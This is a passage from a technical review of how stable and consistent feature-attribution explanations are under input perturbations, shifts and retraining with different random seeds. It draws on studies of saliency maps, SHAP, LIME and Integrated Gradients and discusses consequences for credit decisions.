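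Deliberate changes affect explanations much more than random ones because images have so many pixels. In a simple model, the output is S = g(wᵀx), where wᵀx is a weighted sum of the pixels and g is a smooth curve. Adding a small change δ to the image changes every gradient score by approximately the fraction (wᵀδ) × g″/g′, where g′ and g″ are the first and second derivatives of g. If δ has random signs, most of the terms in wᵀδ cancel, but an attacker can match each sign to that of the corresponding weight so that all the terms add up. With d equally important pixels, the attacker's sum is about √d times the typical random one, or about 220 times for 50,000 pixels. Every score in this model changes by the same fraction, so the ranking of pixels stays the same. A real network combines many such units that change by different fractions, so the ranking can change. Explanations of smaller images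 were harder to attack, which fits this account.

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the maps differ before and after the attack because the network itself is fragile, not because the explanation methods are at fault. A gradient map is supposed to show how sensitive the network is at one exact input, and they say it does this correctly in both cases.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) found a failure of saliency methods that the network did not cause. They trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ranged from 0 to 1. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate. The network's predictions and all its later internal values stayed exactly the same.

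A network with one input pixel illustrates how the shift affected the explanations. Suppose the network computes 2x and the pixel x is 0.75, so the output is 1.5. The gradient is 2, and gradient times input, a common attribution method, is 1.5. After the shift, the pixel is −0.25 and the adjusted network computes 2x + 2. The output is still 1.5 and the gradient is still 2, but gradient times input is now −0.5.

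In the experiment, plain gradients did not change, but gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, and Integrated Gradients with zero as the reference input did. Integrated Gradients with a black image as the reference did not change, because the black reference shifts with the data. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the images by a checkerboard pattern instead of a constant, and the explanations with the black reference changed too. When they added a suitably chosen drawing of a cat to every image, several methods showed a cat as the reason the model recognized a digit.

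Strictly speaking, this experiment compares two networks, since some of their constants differ. But every value after the first weighted sum is identical, so the experiment avoids the usual objection to agreement tests, that the reasoning may have changed along with the explanation. The explanations disagree because a pixel value of 0 meant black before the shift and white afterwards. Integrated Gradients with a zero reference therefore compared the digit first with a black picture and then with a white one. A user who sees only the two heat maps cannot tell that the reference picture changed.

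### Which inputs count as similar?

Adding random noise to each feature is an easy way to create similar inputs, but it can produce inputs that never occur, such as a 19-year-old loan applicant with 25 years of employment. It also doesn't work for categories such as marital status. The data on criminal defendants consist of categories, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola took their similar inputs from the roughly 600 real cases in the test set. This avoids impossible inputs, but leaves cases with no close neighbours almost untested.

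In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) measure how well explanations of similar inputs agree. They divide the data into clusters of about ten cases. To make a similar input, they move each numerical feature a short way (5% by default) towards the centre of a nearby cluster, and occasionally copy a category from it. They make at least 100 such inputs for each case and discard those that the model puts in a different class. They then average the rank correlations between the original explanation and those of the remaining inputs.

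Vascotto and colleagues say that a good stability measure should give realistic neighbours higher scores than random ones. The same method explaining the same model can therefore look stable or unstable depending on how the tester made the neighbours. Realistic neighbours are better for predicting what users will see, but random ones can reveal weaknesses that an attacker might exploit. The filter on predictions also allows large changes in the model's output, since its confidence can fall from 0.99 to 0.51 without changing the class.

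In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration propose stability as the first of four criteria for judging explanations in medical devices. They tested a model that detects breast lesions on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion, and compared heat maps from two methods as they varied the X-ray dose and rotated the image. The model's accuracy stayed stable, but the agreement between heat maps fluctuated notably. This is good evidence that heat maps can vary under conditions that occur in hospitals, at least for changes in dose. But the rotation they illustrate is 50 degrees, which few people would call small. Stable accuracy over a set of images also does not mean that the model gave each image the same answer at every dose.

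Text has no natural equivalent of faint noise. Researchers can replace a word with a synonym or paraphrase the sentence, but they then have to decide whether the model treats the two versions as equivalent, as a reader would. Tests based on word substitution try to check this, so that, as in the other tests of this kind, researchers look for matching reasoning before they expect matching explanations.

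### Is a shared label enough?

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, published in April 2026, treats inputs as similar if they have the same label, so its score needs no measure of distance between inputs. The score is the average cosine similarity between the SHAP scores of all such pairs. The table gives the results for three language models that classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The last column shows how much a model's confidence fell, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the five highest-scored tokens were hidden.

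| Model | Same-label score | Same-label score after swapping in synonyms | Fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| RoBERTa | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.003 |
| DistilBERT | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

On this measure, RoBERTa has the most consistent explanations, and DistilBERT's low scores indicate unstable ones. But a shared label does not make two inputs similar in the sense the argument for stability requires. There are only two labels, so around half of all pairs count as similar. "A lifeless, tedious plot" and "The acting was awful" are both negative, but a model that works properly should rely on "lifeless" and "tedious" in the first and on "awful" in the second. The prediction assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified requires similar inputs as well as similar decisions, and these sentences have no words in common. The score also uses the true labels where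 available, so it can pair a review the model got right with one it got wrong, in which case the decisions differ too.

Cosine similarity adds a technical problem because it compares the two lists of scores entry by entry. If each entry stands for a word in the vocabulary, the two sentences above have a similarity of zero. If each entry stands for a position in the sentence, the score for "lifeless" is compared with the score for "acting". The description of the method does not specify what an entry stands for. Either way, correct explanations of different sentences would usually have low similarity.

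Explanations would score high for similarity if they gave most of the credit to something that appears in every text, such as a full stop. The figures for RoBERTa are consistent with this but do not establish it. Its explanations are the most similar to one another, yet hiding the five tokens they rank highest lowers the model's confidence by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

The synonym test has a similar weakness. It replaces each word with a synonym with a probability of 20%, then recalculates the same-label score among the altered sentences. For BERT the score fell from 0.110 to 0.095, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.021), so the explanations of altered sentences resemble one another slightly less than those of the originals do. The test didn't measure how much any sentence's explanation changed when its words did. That would have required comparing each sentence with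 its own altered version, which would have tested stability on inputs that are actually similar.

### Sharp changes in the model, or chance in the method?

An explanation can change between two similar inputs because the model behaves differently on them, or because the explanation method drew different random samples. Only the first kind of change gives information about the model, but a stability score combines it with the noise from sampling.

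In their simplest experiment, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied LIME and SHAP to two models of the same two-dimensional data. Both methods gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, in which a feature has the same effect everywhere. For a small neural network, their explanations differed considerably between some neighbouring points. Since the methods and data were the same, the most likely cause is the network's more complicated function. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022) give this a theoretical basis in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*. They prove a link between the probability that a model is smooth around an input and the robustness of its explanations, so smoother models lend themselves to more stable explanations.

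Whether an explanation should reproduce a model's sharp changes depends on the explanation's purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an engineer looking for faults wants to see everything that influenced the output, including patches of background noise that matter for one image but not the next. Someone using the model to learn about a subject, such as a disease, wants the influences that persist across similar cases. For that purpose, they suggest, the explanation may need to be more stable than the model. But such an explanation does not describe exactly what the model did with that input.

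Variation from sampling noise has no such justification. As Vascotto and colleagues note, two runs of LIME on an unchanged input can give a feature scores of different sizes or even opposite signs. Lipschitz ratios magnify this noise. Suppose that two runs of LIME on one input typically differ by 0.05. If a tester compares inputs that are 0.001 apart, noise alone gives a ratio of 50, and halving the distance doubles it. Taking the largest ratio over dozens of trials then selects for the noisiest ones. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola do not report repeated runs on unchanged inputs, so some of the instability they found in LIME and SHAP may come from sampling noise. Gradients and Integrated Gradients involve no sampling, so the comparison is less fair to LIME and SHAP than it looks.

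Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, measure sampling noise by itself. They ran each method 50 times on each of 50 unchanged inputs from four tabular datasets to get a distribution of scores for every feature. They then measured how far down the ranking the features stay clearly separate. Two features count as separate if the distance between their distributions is at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For bell-shaped distributions of equal width, the average scores must differ by about 2.7 standard deviations.

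On two of the datasets, SHAP used enough samples to give practically the same scores on every run. For a random forest on those datasets, LIME's reliable ranking was always shorter than SHAP's. On the other two datasets, LIME did at least as well as SHAP for 36% and 16% of the inputs. DiCE, the third method tested, often performed about as well as a control that assigned scores at random. These figures depend on the number of samples allowed, and Conti and colleagues point out that with enough samples the scores would be almost identical from run to run.

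They also warn against treating their measure as a test of correctness. A method that always gives the same explanation can get a perfect score here too, while a faithful method would score poorly if two features mattered almost equally. In the earlier example, with Shapley values of 0.505 and 0.495, the two features would count as separate only if the standard deviation between runs were below 0.004, although a user loses little if the features swap ranks.

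Tests of stability need the same check for sampling noise as comparisons between seeds. Any difference that remains after enough sampling comes from the model or from how the method defines a contribution.

Explanations with this kind of noise can still be accurate. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested three explanation methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes models, which are simple enough for researchers to calculate each feature's contribution directly. LIME was the least robust of the three, but its scores were the closest to the calculated contributions.

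## How much do explanations differ between models trained on the same task?

Stability tests alter the input but keep the same model. To test whether an explanation depends on randomness in training, researchers retrain the model with a different seed and compare explanations of the same input. These explanations range from nearly identical to barely more alike than chance, depending on the task, model type and explanation method.

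### The many-seeds experiment

The full procedure has five steps, though many studies leave one out.

1. Train many models with the same architecture, data and settings, changing only the seed.
2. Keep the models whose accuracy is practically equal.
3. Keep the test inputs on which all the remaining models predict the same class.
4. Explain each model's prediction on each of those inputs, using one explanation method.
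5. Score the agreement of every pair of explanations of the same input. A hundred models give 4,950 pairs.

Step 2 filters models by accuracy because, if one model were clearly better than the others, people could use it and ignore the others' explanations. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) trained 200 versions of a French text classifier, whose accuracy on 1,000 test articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The best 100 scored between 95.4% and 96.6%, a gap of 12 articles, which was not statistically significant by their test. On 10,000 articles, the same percentages would be a clear difference, so whether two models count as equally accurate depends partly on the size of the test set. Bogaert and colleagues accept this, but point out that researchers can always train more models until enough of them match.

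The filter on predictions ensures that the explanations are of the same answer, but it also removes every input on which the models disagree. These inputs are probably harder, so the reported agreement may be higher than it would be for a typical input. The filter becomes stricter with more models, because a single different prediction excludes an input. As in stability tests, the filter doesn't account for differences in confidence.

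### Digits and chest X-rays

Watson and colleagues ran an early version of this experiment on images, without the filter on predictions. Their consistency score depends on how well a simple classifier can tell two models' attributions apart. If the classifier's accuracy is M, the separability of models a and b is S(a, b) = 2|M − 0.5|, and consistency is 1 minus the average separability across all pairs compared.

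Most of Watson and colleagues' models classified handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. These included a plain network with two hidden layers, several convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters, and a support vector machine (SVM), an older method that does not use a neural network. For a medical task, they used 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for oedema, a build-up of fluid, and fine-tuned DenseNet-121, a large image network. Fine-tuning means training a network a little further on the task at hand after it has already been trained on a large general collection (pretraining).

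They then changed the order of the training data, the random seed, or the dropout rate. The table gives the consistency of SHAP explanations.

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Order changed | Seed changed | Dropout rate changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Digits | 94% | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 99% | 0.19 | 0.23 | – |
| Plain network | Digits | 98% | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
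| Two-layer convolutional network | Digits | 99% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| One-layer convolutional network | Digits | 98% | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| ResNet18 (a deeper network) | Digits | 99% | 0 | 0 | – |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | 76% | – | 0.33 | – |

For the neural networks, explanations differed by similar amounts whichever of the three factors Watson and colleagues changed. But they made only 2 to 12 comparisons per model, too few to detect modest differences, and changing the dropout rate alters a training setting as well as the random choices. Apicella and colleagues used much larger pools of models, so their study is better suited to separating the effects.

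The SVM's high score shows that the measure can detect agreement when it exists. SVM training has a single best solution, so retraining with a different seed should give nearly the same model.

A consistency of 0 can result from even slight differences between the models' explanations, if they are regular enough for the classifier to identify the model every time. The score of 0.33 for X-rays means that the classifier was right about 83% of the time. This higher score doesn't show that the X-ray networks are more consistent than the digit networks, because the images are different and the X-ray networks all started from a pretrained network. The X-ray networks' own predictions were right only 76% of the time, so two of them could disagree about nearly half the images, and some of the differences between their explanations may come from different predictions.

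Sampling noise in SHAP is unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores, because Integrated Gradients, which involves no sampling, scored even lower (0 for the two-layer convolutional network and 0.17 for the X-ray network).

Watson and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the models, not the explanation methods. They also scored the explanations for quality, for example by checking whether an explanation correctly predicts how the output changes when the input does. These scores correlated only weakly with consistency (0.4 and −0.3), which does not show that the explanations were faithful. Their comparison of the networks' internal layers is better evidence. The final layers of retrained digit networks were very similar, but the convolutional layers were not. However, two networks can represent the same pen stroke with different internal values, so this result does not establish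 that they relied on different parts of the image.

### Two hundred versions of a language model

In the earliest of these studies on text, *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained classifiers with ten seeds each and explained them with attention weights, gradients and LIME. On average, 40–60% of the most important words or other units differed between seeds. Attention varied especially on the diabetes records, where Wiegreffe and Pinter also found large differences between seeds.

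Bogaert and colleagues used far more models. They fine-tuned 200 copies of CamemBERT, a French language model with 110 million weights, to classify articles from the website of the Belgian broadcaster RTBF as news or opinion. The seed set the starting weights of a small new classification layer, the order of the articles, and which parts of the network dropout switched off. They explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which involves no sampling.

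The study measured agreement on two short news texts, using 100 equally accurate models to produce 100 explanations of each text. It split the 100 explanations at random into two groups of 50, joined each group into one long list of scores, and computed the correlation between the lists, repeating this for 10,000 random splits. Each result is roughly the average correlation over 50 random pairs of models. Identical explanations would give a correlation of 1 and random ones 0.

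| Models compared | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 100 most accurate | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 100 closest in accuracy | 0.13 | 0.38 |

These correlations are low, and the accuracy filter hardly changes them. The gap between the texts matters more. Two texts are too few to say what is typical, but they show that a single figure for a model would hide large differences between inputs.

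Different patterns of disagreement can also produce the same average correlation. The average would be about 0.5 if every pair of models had a correlation of about 0.5. It would also be about 0.5 if 100 models formed two groups of 50, with a correlation of 1 within each group and 0 between them. Three explanations of one article about a parliamentary motion look more like the second case. For two of the seeds, the explanation highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and the openings of clauses. For the third, it highlighted the political actors, such as "parties", "government" and "the European Union". All three models correctly classified the article as news.

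Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, asked what makes explanations more or less sensitive to the seed. They again fine-tuned 200 models per dataset, using CamemBERT for French and a similar model, RoBERTa, for English. They correlated each model's explanation with the average explanation of all the others, then averaged these correlations to get their score.

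Their simplest dataset has 10,000 ten-word sentences. Each sentence contains either "John" or "James", and the name determines its class. They kept 100 models with perfect accuracy and compared the models' explanations of 80 sentences. Agreement was almost perfect, and only the name received a high score. When they shuffled the words of every sentence and trained new models, agreement fell slightly. The drop was statistically significant for all but one sentence.

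Next, they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The models still learned the task perfectly, but agreement in that class fell to about 0.7. A feature attribution can score only words that are present, so no word in these sentences could properly receive the credit. Agreement between random explanations would have been about 0, so something else was producing the agreement. Loncour and colleagues noticed that words at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word tended to get higher scores.

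This result can be compared with the earlier one after a rough conversion. Averaging many explanations cancels out much of what is peculiar to each model, so a single explanation correlates better with the average than with another single explanation. If every pair of explanations has a correlation of r, each explanation's correlation with the average of many others is about √r. A score of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between pairs, and the two French news texts would score about 0.38 and 0.65 on the newer measure. The texts differ in length, but both studies use the same explanation method and the same zero point. By this comparison, explanations of sentences with no marker word agreed at least as well as explanations of real news articles.

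Loncour and colleagues compared two real tasks, classifying the French articles as news or opinion and classifying English abstracts as astrophysics or mathematics. The task made a larger difference than the class or the word order. They suggest that the abstracts are easier to explain consistently because the two fields use distinctive words, whereas telling news from opinion depends more on how words relate. The models were also more accurate on the abstracts, at 99.8% against about 96%. But vocabulary may not be the whole reason, because the abstracts are less than half as long as the articles and the two sets of classifiers came from different pretrained models.

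### One pretrained network or ten

In both of these studies, the models for each task started from the same pretrained weights. Only the small classification layer started from random values, and fine-tuning lasted one or two passes through the data. The 100 models that Bogaert and colleagues kept therefore sample the variation from fine-tuning, but they all come from a single pretraining run. If pretraining had led CamemBERT to give extra weight to the first word of a sentence, all 100 models could inherit that tendency, and their explanations would agree about the first word for that reason. The chest X-ray networks also shared a starting point, so the same could happen with them and with the classifiers that Zafar and colleagues compared.

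A stricter test uses models that do not share pretrained weights. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) used ten of the MultiBERTs, language models that were each pretrained separately from different random weights. They fine-tuned all ten to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and compared explanations for all 45 pairs of models using Jaccard@25% and Spearman's correlation.

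They were testing their own explanation method, ALTI, against several based on gradients. Each layer of these language models builds a new vector for every word by mixing in vectors from the other words. ALTI measures how close each contribution is to the resulting vector, counts closer ones as more important, and traces the contributions back through all the layers to the original words. On both measures, ALTI's explanations agreed more across the ten models than those of the gradient methods.

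ALTI's advantage may have two sources. First, it seems to find words that matter to the model. When Ferrando and colleagues deleted the words it ranked highest, the model's confidence fell by 0.317 on average, compared with 0.223 for the best gradient method. Second, ALTI ignores the classification layer on top of the network, so it gives the same scores whichever class someone wants explained. Its scores therefore can't reflect differences between models in that layer, which may make the models look more alike.

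Even separately pretrained models are not fully independent, because they share an architecture and usually the same training text. None of these studies fine-tunes both models that share pretraining and models pretrained separately on the same task and scores them the same way, so they do not show how much of the agreement comes from shared pretraining.

### Tabular data and heart recordings

Models for tabular data are usually trained from scratch, so they share no pretraining. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares models' SHAP explanations on 24 datasets, using only inputs on which the models' predictions agree. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between feature rankings and the share of pairs with a correlation below 0.5.

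| Models compared | Average correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree-based models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| A linear and a tree-based model | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| A neural network and a tree-based model | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| A linear model and a neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

The neural networks in each pair have the same architecture, and the preprint attributes their disagreement to differences in starting weights and training order. Retraining a network from scratch therefore changed the explanations almost as much as replacing it with a different kind of model.

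That figure weakens another of the preprint's conclusions, that randomness in training explains none of the disagreement. The preprint based this conclusion on pairs of XGBoost models (which combine many decision trees) trained with different random seeds. The paired models' explanations had a correlation of exactly 1.000 on all 20 datasets. But at its default settings XGBoost uses all the data and all the features for every tree, so changing the seed has no effect and the two models in each pair were identical.

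The amount of training data seems to matter too. When Hwang and colleagues varied the training seed and SHAP's sampling separately, the training seed generally caused more disagreement than the sampling on their two small datasets, of 392 patients and 988 loan applicants. The sampling caused more on two datasets with about 45,000 people each. A wider range of models can fit a small dataset equally well. Their training seed also affected the choice of model settings, so its effect includes more than random weights and data order.

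*Signal or noise?*, a 2026 medical study, compared explanations of neural networks trained with different random starting weights to diagnose heart conditions from electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. Agreement between the explanations depended much more on the explanation method than on the diagnosis. The average correlation was 0.82 with SmoothGrad but only 0.29 with Guided GradCAM, a method that combines gradients with the activity of one of the network's later layers. Averaged over all methods, the correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.62 across diagnoses.

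The networks are the same whichever explanation method is used, so differences between them cannot alone explain the gap between 0.29 and 0.82. SmoothGrad's averaging blurs fine detail, which may remove real differences between the networks as well as noise. A report that retrained models "agree" or "disagree" therefore means little unless it names the explanation method.

The other results are harder to compare. The correlations for text, tables and heart recordings all have a chance level of about zero, but the scope for partial agreement is very different in a table with eight columns and a heart recording with thousands of readings. The consistency scores of Watson and colleagues are not comparable with any of these correlations, because they measure whether a classifier can tell attributions apart rather than how similar they are.

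### When another seed would have given another reason

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the "principal reasons". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* explains that these must relate to factors the lender's system scored, and that the lender may not leave out any principal reason. The rules do not prescribe one method for selecting the reasons.

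Suppose a bank trains a neural network with one random seed, and the network rejects an applicant because of her credit history. An equally accurate network trained with another seed would have rejected her because of her savings. The correct reason to give her is credit history, since that is what the bank's model used. But the bank had no reason to prefer that model, so the reason depends partly on chance. It is also a poor guide to what she should do next. If she spends a year improving her credit history and the bank retrains its model in the meantime, she may be rejected again because of her savings.

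Bogaert and colleagues raise a similar concern about courts. If an automated judgment had many quite different explanations and nothing in the system favoured any of them, giving the litigant only one would be partly arbitrary, even if it sounded plausible. They argue that anyone explaining such a model should examine how explanations vary across equally accurate versions of it.

None of these experiments measures how often a person's main reason would change if only the training seed changed. An average correlation of 0.55 describes the whole ranking, so it doesn't show whether the top feature changed. Lenders should first check how much SHAP varies between runs on the same model. In one test by Hwang and colleagues on a large credit dataset, two SHAP runs on the same neural network gave different top features 43% of the time.

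Averaging the explanations of 100 models would give a steadier list of reasons, but it might not describe the one model that made the decision. The bank could instead combine the outputs of several models and explain the combined output. In Watson and colleagues' experiments, this raised consistency only slightly, from 0.33 for single X-ray networks to 0.37 for an ensemble of three. A simpler model can remove the problem, but with lower accuracy. Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on 19 features of the text, such as the proportion of adjectives and the use of quotation marks. It gives the same explanation every time, but it was right on 88.9% of the test articles, while the least accurate of the 200 language models was right on 93.1%.

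For some people, the choice of model changes the prediction as well as the explanation. In the main experiment of *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, five models of different types gave the same prediction on only 68.3% of test cases on average. The filter removed the rest. If those removed cases were loan applications, whether each applicant got the loan would depend on which of the five models was used.

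## Why do equally accurate models get different explanations, and what do they share?

Models trained with different seeds often get different explanations because the data don't determine which features a model should use. When two features carry the same information, a model can use either, or any mixture, and predict equally well. The simplest example has only two columns of data, and its explanations can be worked out by hand.

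### A column and its copy

Suppose a table has a column x₁ and a column x₂ that is an exact copy of it, perhaps because two departments recorded the same measurement. Consider the models

f(x) = a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂

where a is a number between 0 and 1. In every row x₂ equals x₁, so the output is x₁ whatever the value of a. All of these models give the same predictions on the data, but their explanations differ. The gradient is (a, 1 − a), and for a row where both columns are 1, the Shapley values with a zero baseline are the same two numbers.

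| Model | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Output at (1, 1) | Output at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| a = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | −0.8 |

The two models have different top features, and both explanations are faithful, since the scores are exactly the weights that each model applies.

The last column of the table shows that the models are different functions, equivalent only on the data. Their outputs have opposite signs when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, an input that does not appear in the data.

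In the 2017 paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed a well-known axiom for explanation methods called implementation invariance. It requires that two networks get the same attributions if they give the same output for every possible input, however they work inside. The axiom doesn't apply to the models with a = 0.9 and a = 0.1, because their outputs differ at (1, −1). It rarely applies to retrained networks either, so using its name for agreement across training runs, as *EXCODER* does, makes the axiom sound much more demanding than it is.

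The explanations differ only because of how the models behave on inputs outside the data. The two columns are equal in every row, but the gradient measures the effect of changing x₁ while x₂ stays fixed, and the Shapley calculation evaluates the model at (1, 0). Training did not constrain the model's output where the columns differ, and no accuracy test on similar data would check it.

Some versions of SHAP avoid such inputs by filling in absent features with values that fit the ones present. Here x₁ determines x₂, so these versions give each column 0.5 in every model. The explanations now agree, but they no longer show which column a model uses. The agreement also depends on the copy being exact. For standardised columns with a correlation of 0.8, the scores at (1, 1) are 0.58 and 0.42 when a = 0.9, and the reverse when a = 0.1, so the two models again have different top features. Caraker,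 Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, conclude more generally that this kind of SHAP does not remove the conflict when the correlated features have equal causal effects.

### What decides between the columns

If the data do not determine a, some other part of the training must. Suppose a program fits two separate weights, w₁ and w₂, by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Because the columns are equal in every row, each step changes both weights by the same amount. Their sum moves towards 1, but their difference stays the same. Starting weights of 0.5 and −0.3 end up at 0.9 and 0.1, while −0.3 and 0.5 end up at 0.1 and 0.9. The order of the rows does not affect this difference, so which feature ranks first depends entirely on the random starting weights.

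Many training programs add a penalty on large weights, usually the sum of their squares. In this example, the penalty is a² + (1 − a)², which is 0.82 for both a = 0.9 and a = 0.1 and reaches its minimum of 0.5 at a = 0.5. With this penalty, every run ends at a = 0.5, and explanations agree perfectly across seeds. The data haven't changed, so this agreement comes from the shared training recipe, which limits its value as evidence about the task.

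Another method, the lasso, penalises the sum of the weights' absolute sizes. That sum is 1 for every a between 0 and 1, so the penalty does not favour any mixture. A standard fitting procedure that starts from zero and updates the columns in order will put all the weight on the first column. Runs with a hundred different seeds would therefore all put the weight on x₁, and if the two columns were swapped in the file, they would all put it on x₂.

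Boosted decision trees have a different mechanism. Training adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. When two features are correlated, the one that the first tree splits on absorbs most of their shared signal and leaves less for the other. In an idealised model, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the favoured feature gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other, where ρ is the correlation, or about 5.3 times when ρ is 0.9. Their experiments with XGBoost gave much smaller ratios, of 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep, so the formula is a poor guide to the size of the effect. In a random forest, trees are trained independently, and the imbalance shrinks as the number of trees grows.

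Exact copies of a feature are rare in real tables, but near copies can substitute for each other too. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a search for near-optimal models that use only a few features. The search ran on an artificial dataset with 1,000 features, many of them correlated. Among the 1,000 good models it saved, feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600 and had a similar importance score.

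### Starting weights, data order and dropout

In the copied-column example, the starting weights matter and the data order does not. The experiment by Apicella and colleagues allows a comparison with real networks, because it varies these sources of randomness separately. They used three tabular datasets and two image datasets:

- ISOLET has 617 acoustic measurements of people saying the letters of the alphabet.
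- Optical Recognition of Handwritten Digits has images reduced to 64 numbers.
- Waveform has 21 measurements of artificial signals in three classes.
- Fashion-MNIST has small grey pictures of clothing.
- CIFAR-10 has small colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

The tabular models were plain networks with two hidden layers, and the image models were ResNet-20s, a type of convolutional network. For each dataset and each of four batch sizes (the number of examples processed in each training step), Apicella and colleagues trained four pools of networks: one each for starting weights, data order and dropout, and one for all three together. Across all the datasets, they trained 80 pools containing 8,000 networks in total.

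They tried ten accuracy tolerances for the Rashomon set, from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. For each tolerance, they counted the qualifying models and measured the share of test inputs on which at least two of them predicted different classes. Finally, they explained the predictions with gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, and computed the top-k overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. The table summarises the usual pattern on the tabular datasets.

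| What varied | Models within the tolerance | Disagreement in predictions | Top-k overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Fewest | High | Low |
| Data order | Most | Low | High |
| Dropout pattern | Nearly as many | Low | High |
| All three | About as few as for starting weights | High | Low |

So starting weights had the largest effect on explanations, and varying everything else as well added little. The same ordering appeared with all four explanation methods, apart from some swaps between conditions with similar scores, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk of one method. It also doesn't simply reflect different predictions, because the overlap includes only pairs that agree on the class.

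The results also show that the number of good models is a poor guide to how much they differ. Pools with varying data order had the most models within the tolerance, yet those models disagreed less. This is more striking because disagreement was measured as the share of inputs on which some pair of models disagrees, and adding a model to a set cannot lower that share.

One limitation is that every model in a data-order or dropout pool started from the same seed-0 weights. Networks trained from those weights stayed fairly similar, but networks trained from another shared starting point might spread out more.

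On the image datasets, the source of randomness made much less difference to how much the models' explanations overlapped. For up to about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, at least two models of similar accuracy gave different predictions, compared with less than a fifth for Fashion-MNIST. Loosening the accuracy tolerance admitted many more models but barely changed the overlap between their explanations.

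Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar visual features whatever their starting weights. They rightly treat this as a hypothesis, because the image experiments differ from the tabular ones in both data and architecture. They also suggest that chance overlap is more likely for CIFAR-10, where the top 10% contains about 307 values. But two random rankings share an average of 10% of their top 10%, regardless of the number of features. Patterns common to many photographs, such as a subject near the middle, are a more plausible explanation for the overlap.

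The weaker effect of starting weights on images could be partly due to the learning rate rather than to anything about images. The image networks had a learning rate 100 times higher than the tabular ones, with the same penalty on squared weights. In the copied-column model with a constant learning rate, the image settings would remove at least 80% of a starting difference between the two weights, while the tabular settings would remove less than 2%. Real networks are far more complicated than this model.

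### The model's seed or the explainer's seed

The other source of variation is chance in the explanation method. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) compared the two sources in models that predict whether students will pass an online course. The models' inputs were weekly records of behaviour, such as how often a student paused a video or submitted a quiz. The contrastive explanation method generated the explanations. It searches for a small change to a student's record that would change the prediction, and scores each feature by how much it has to change.

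For each of four courses, Swamy trained five networks with different seeds and explained their predictions for the same 100 students. She then ran the explainer with five seeds on the most accurate network. The feature scores changed a great deal with the network's seed but much less with the explainer's seed, which hardly affected them in two courses. In a course on signal processing, where the networks' balanced accuracy averaged 98%, the time spent on videos in week 10 scored 0.34 for one network and 0.00 for another. The share of videos that students replayed mattered for only two of the five networks.

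Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the explainer's seed mattered more when they used SHAP on large datasets. When they reran SHAP on one network, the top feature stayed the same 96–97% of the time on their two small datasets, but only 70% of the time on a large credit dataset. Dataset size is not the only factor, since two of the courses in Swamy's comparison had over 5,000 students and still showed little explainer noise.

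The explanation methods differ in how they use chance. Hwang and colleagues' version of SHAP fills in absent features from a random sample of 100 cases, while the contrastive method searches for one suitable change. A comparison of the two seeds therefore applies only to the explainer and amount of sampling used, and anyone who changes either has to repeat the comparison.

### From one model to the task

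Caraker and colleagues proved, and checked by computer, that when good models disagree about the order of two features, no ranking can be faithful to each model, the same for every model, and complete, meaning that it puts one feature of every pair ahead of the other. If one model relies more on x₁ and another more on x₂, a complete ranking shared by both must put one feature first, so it is wrong about one of the models.

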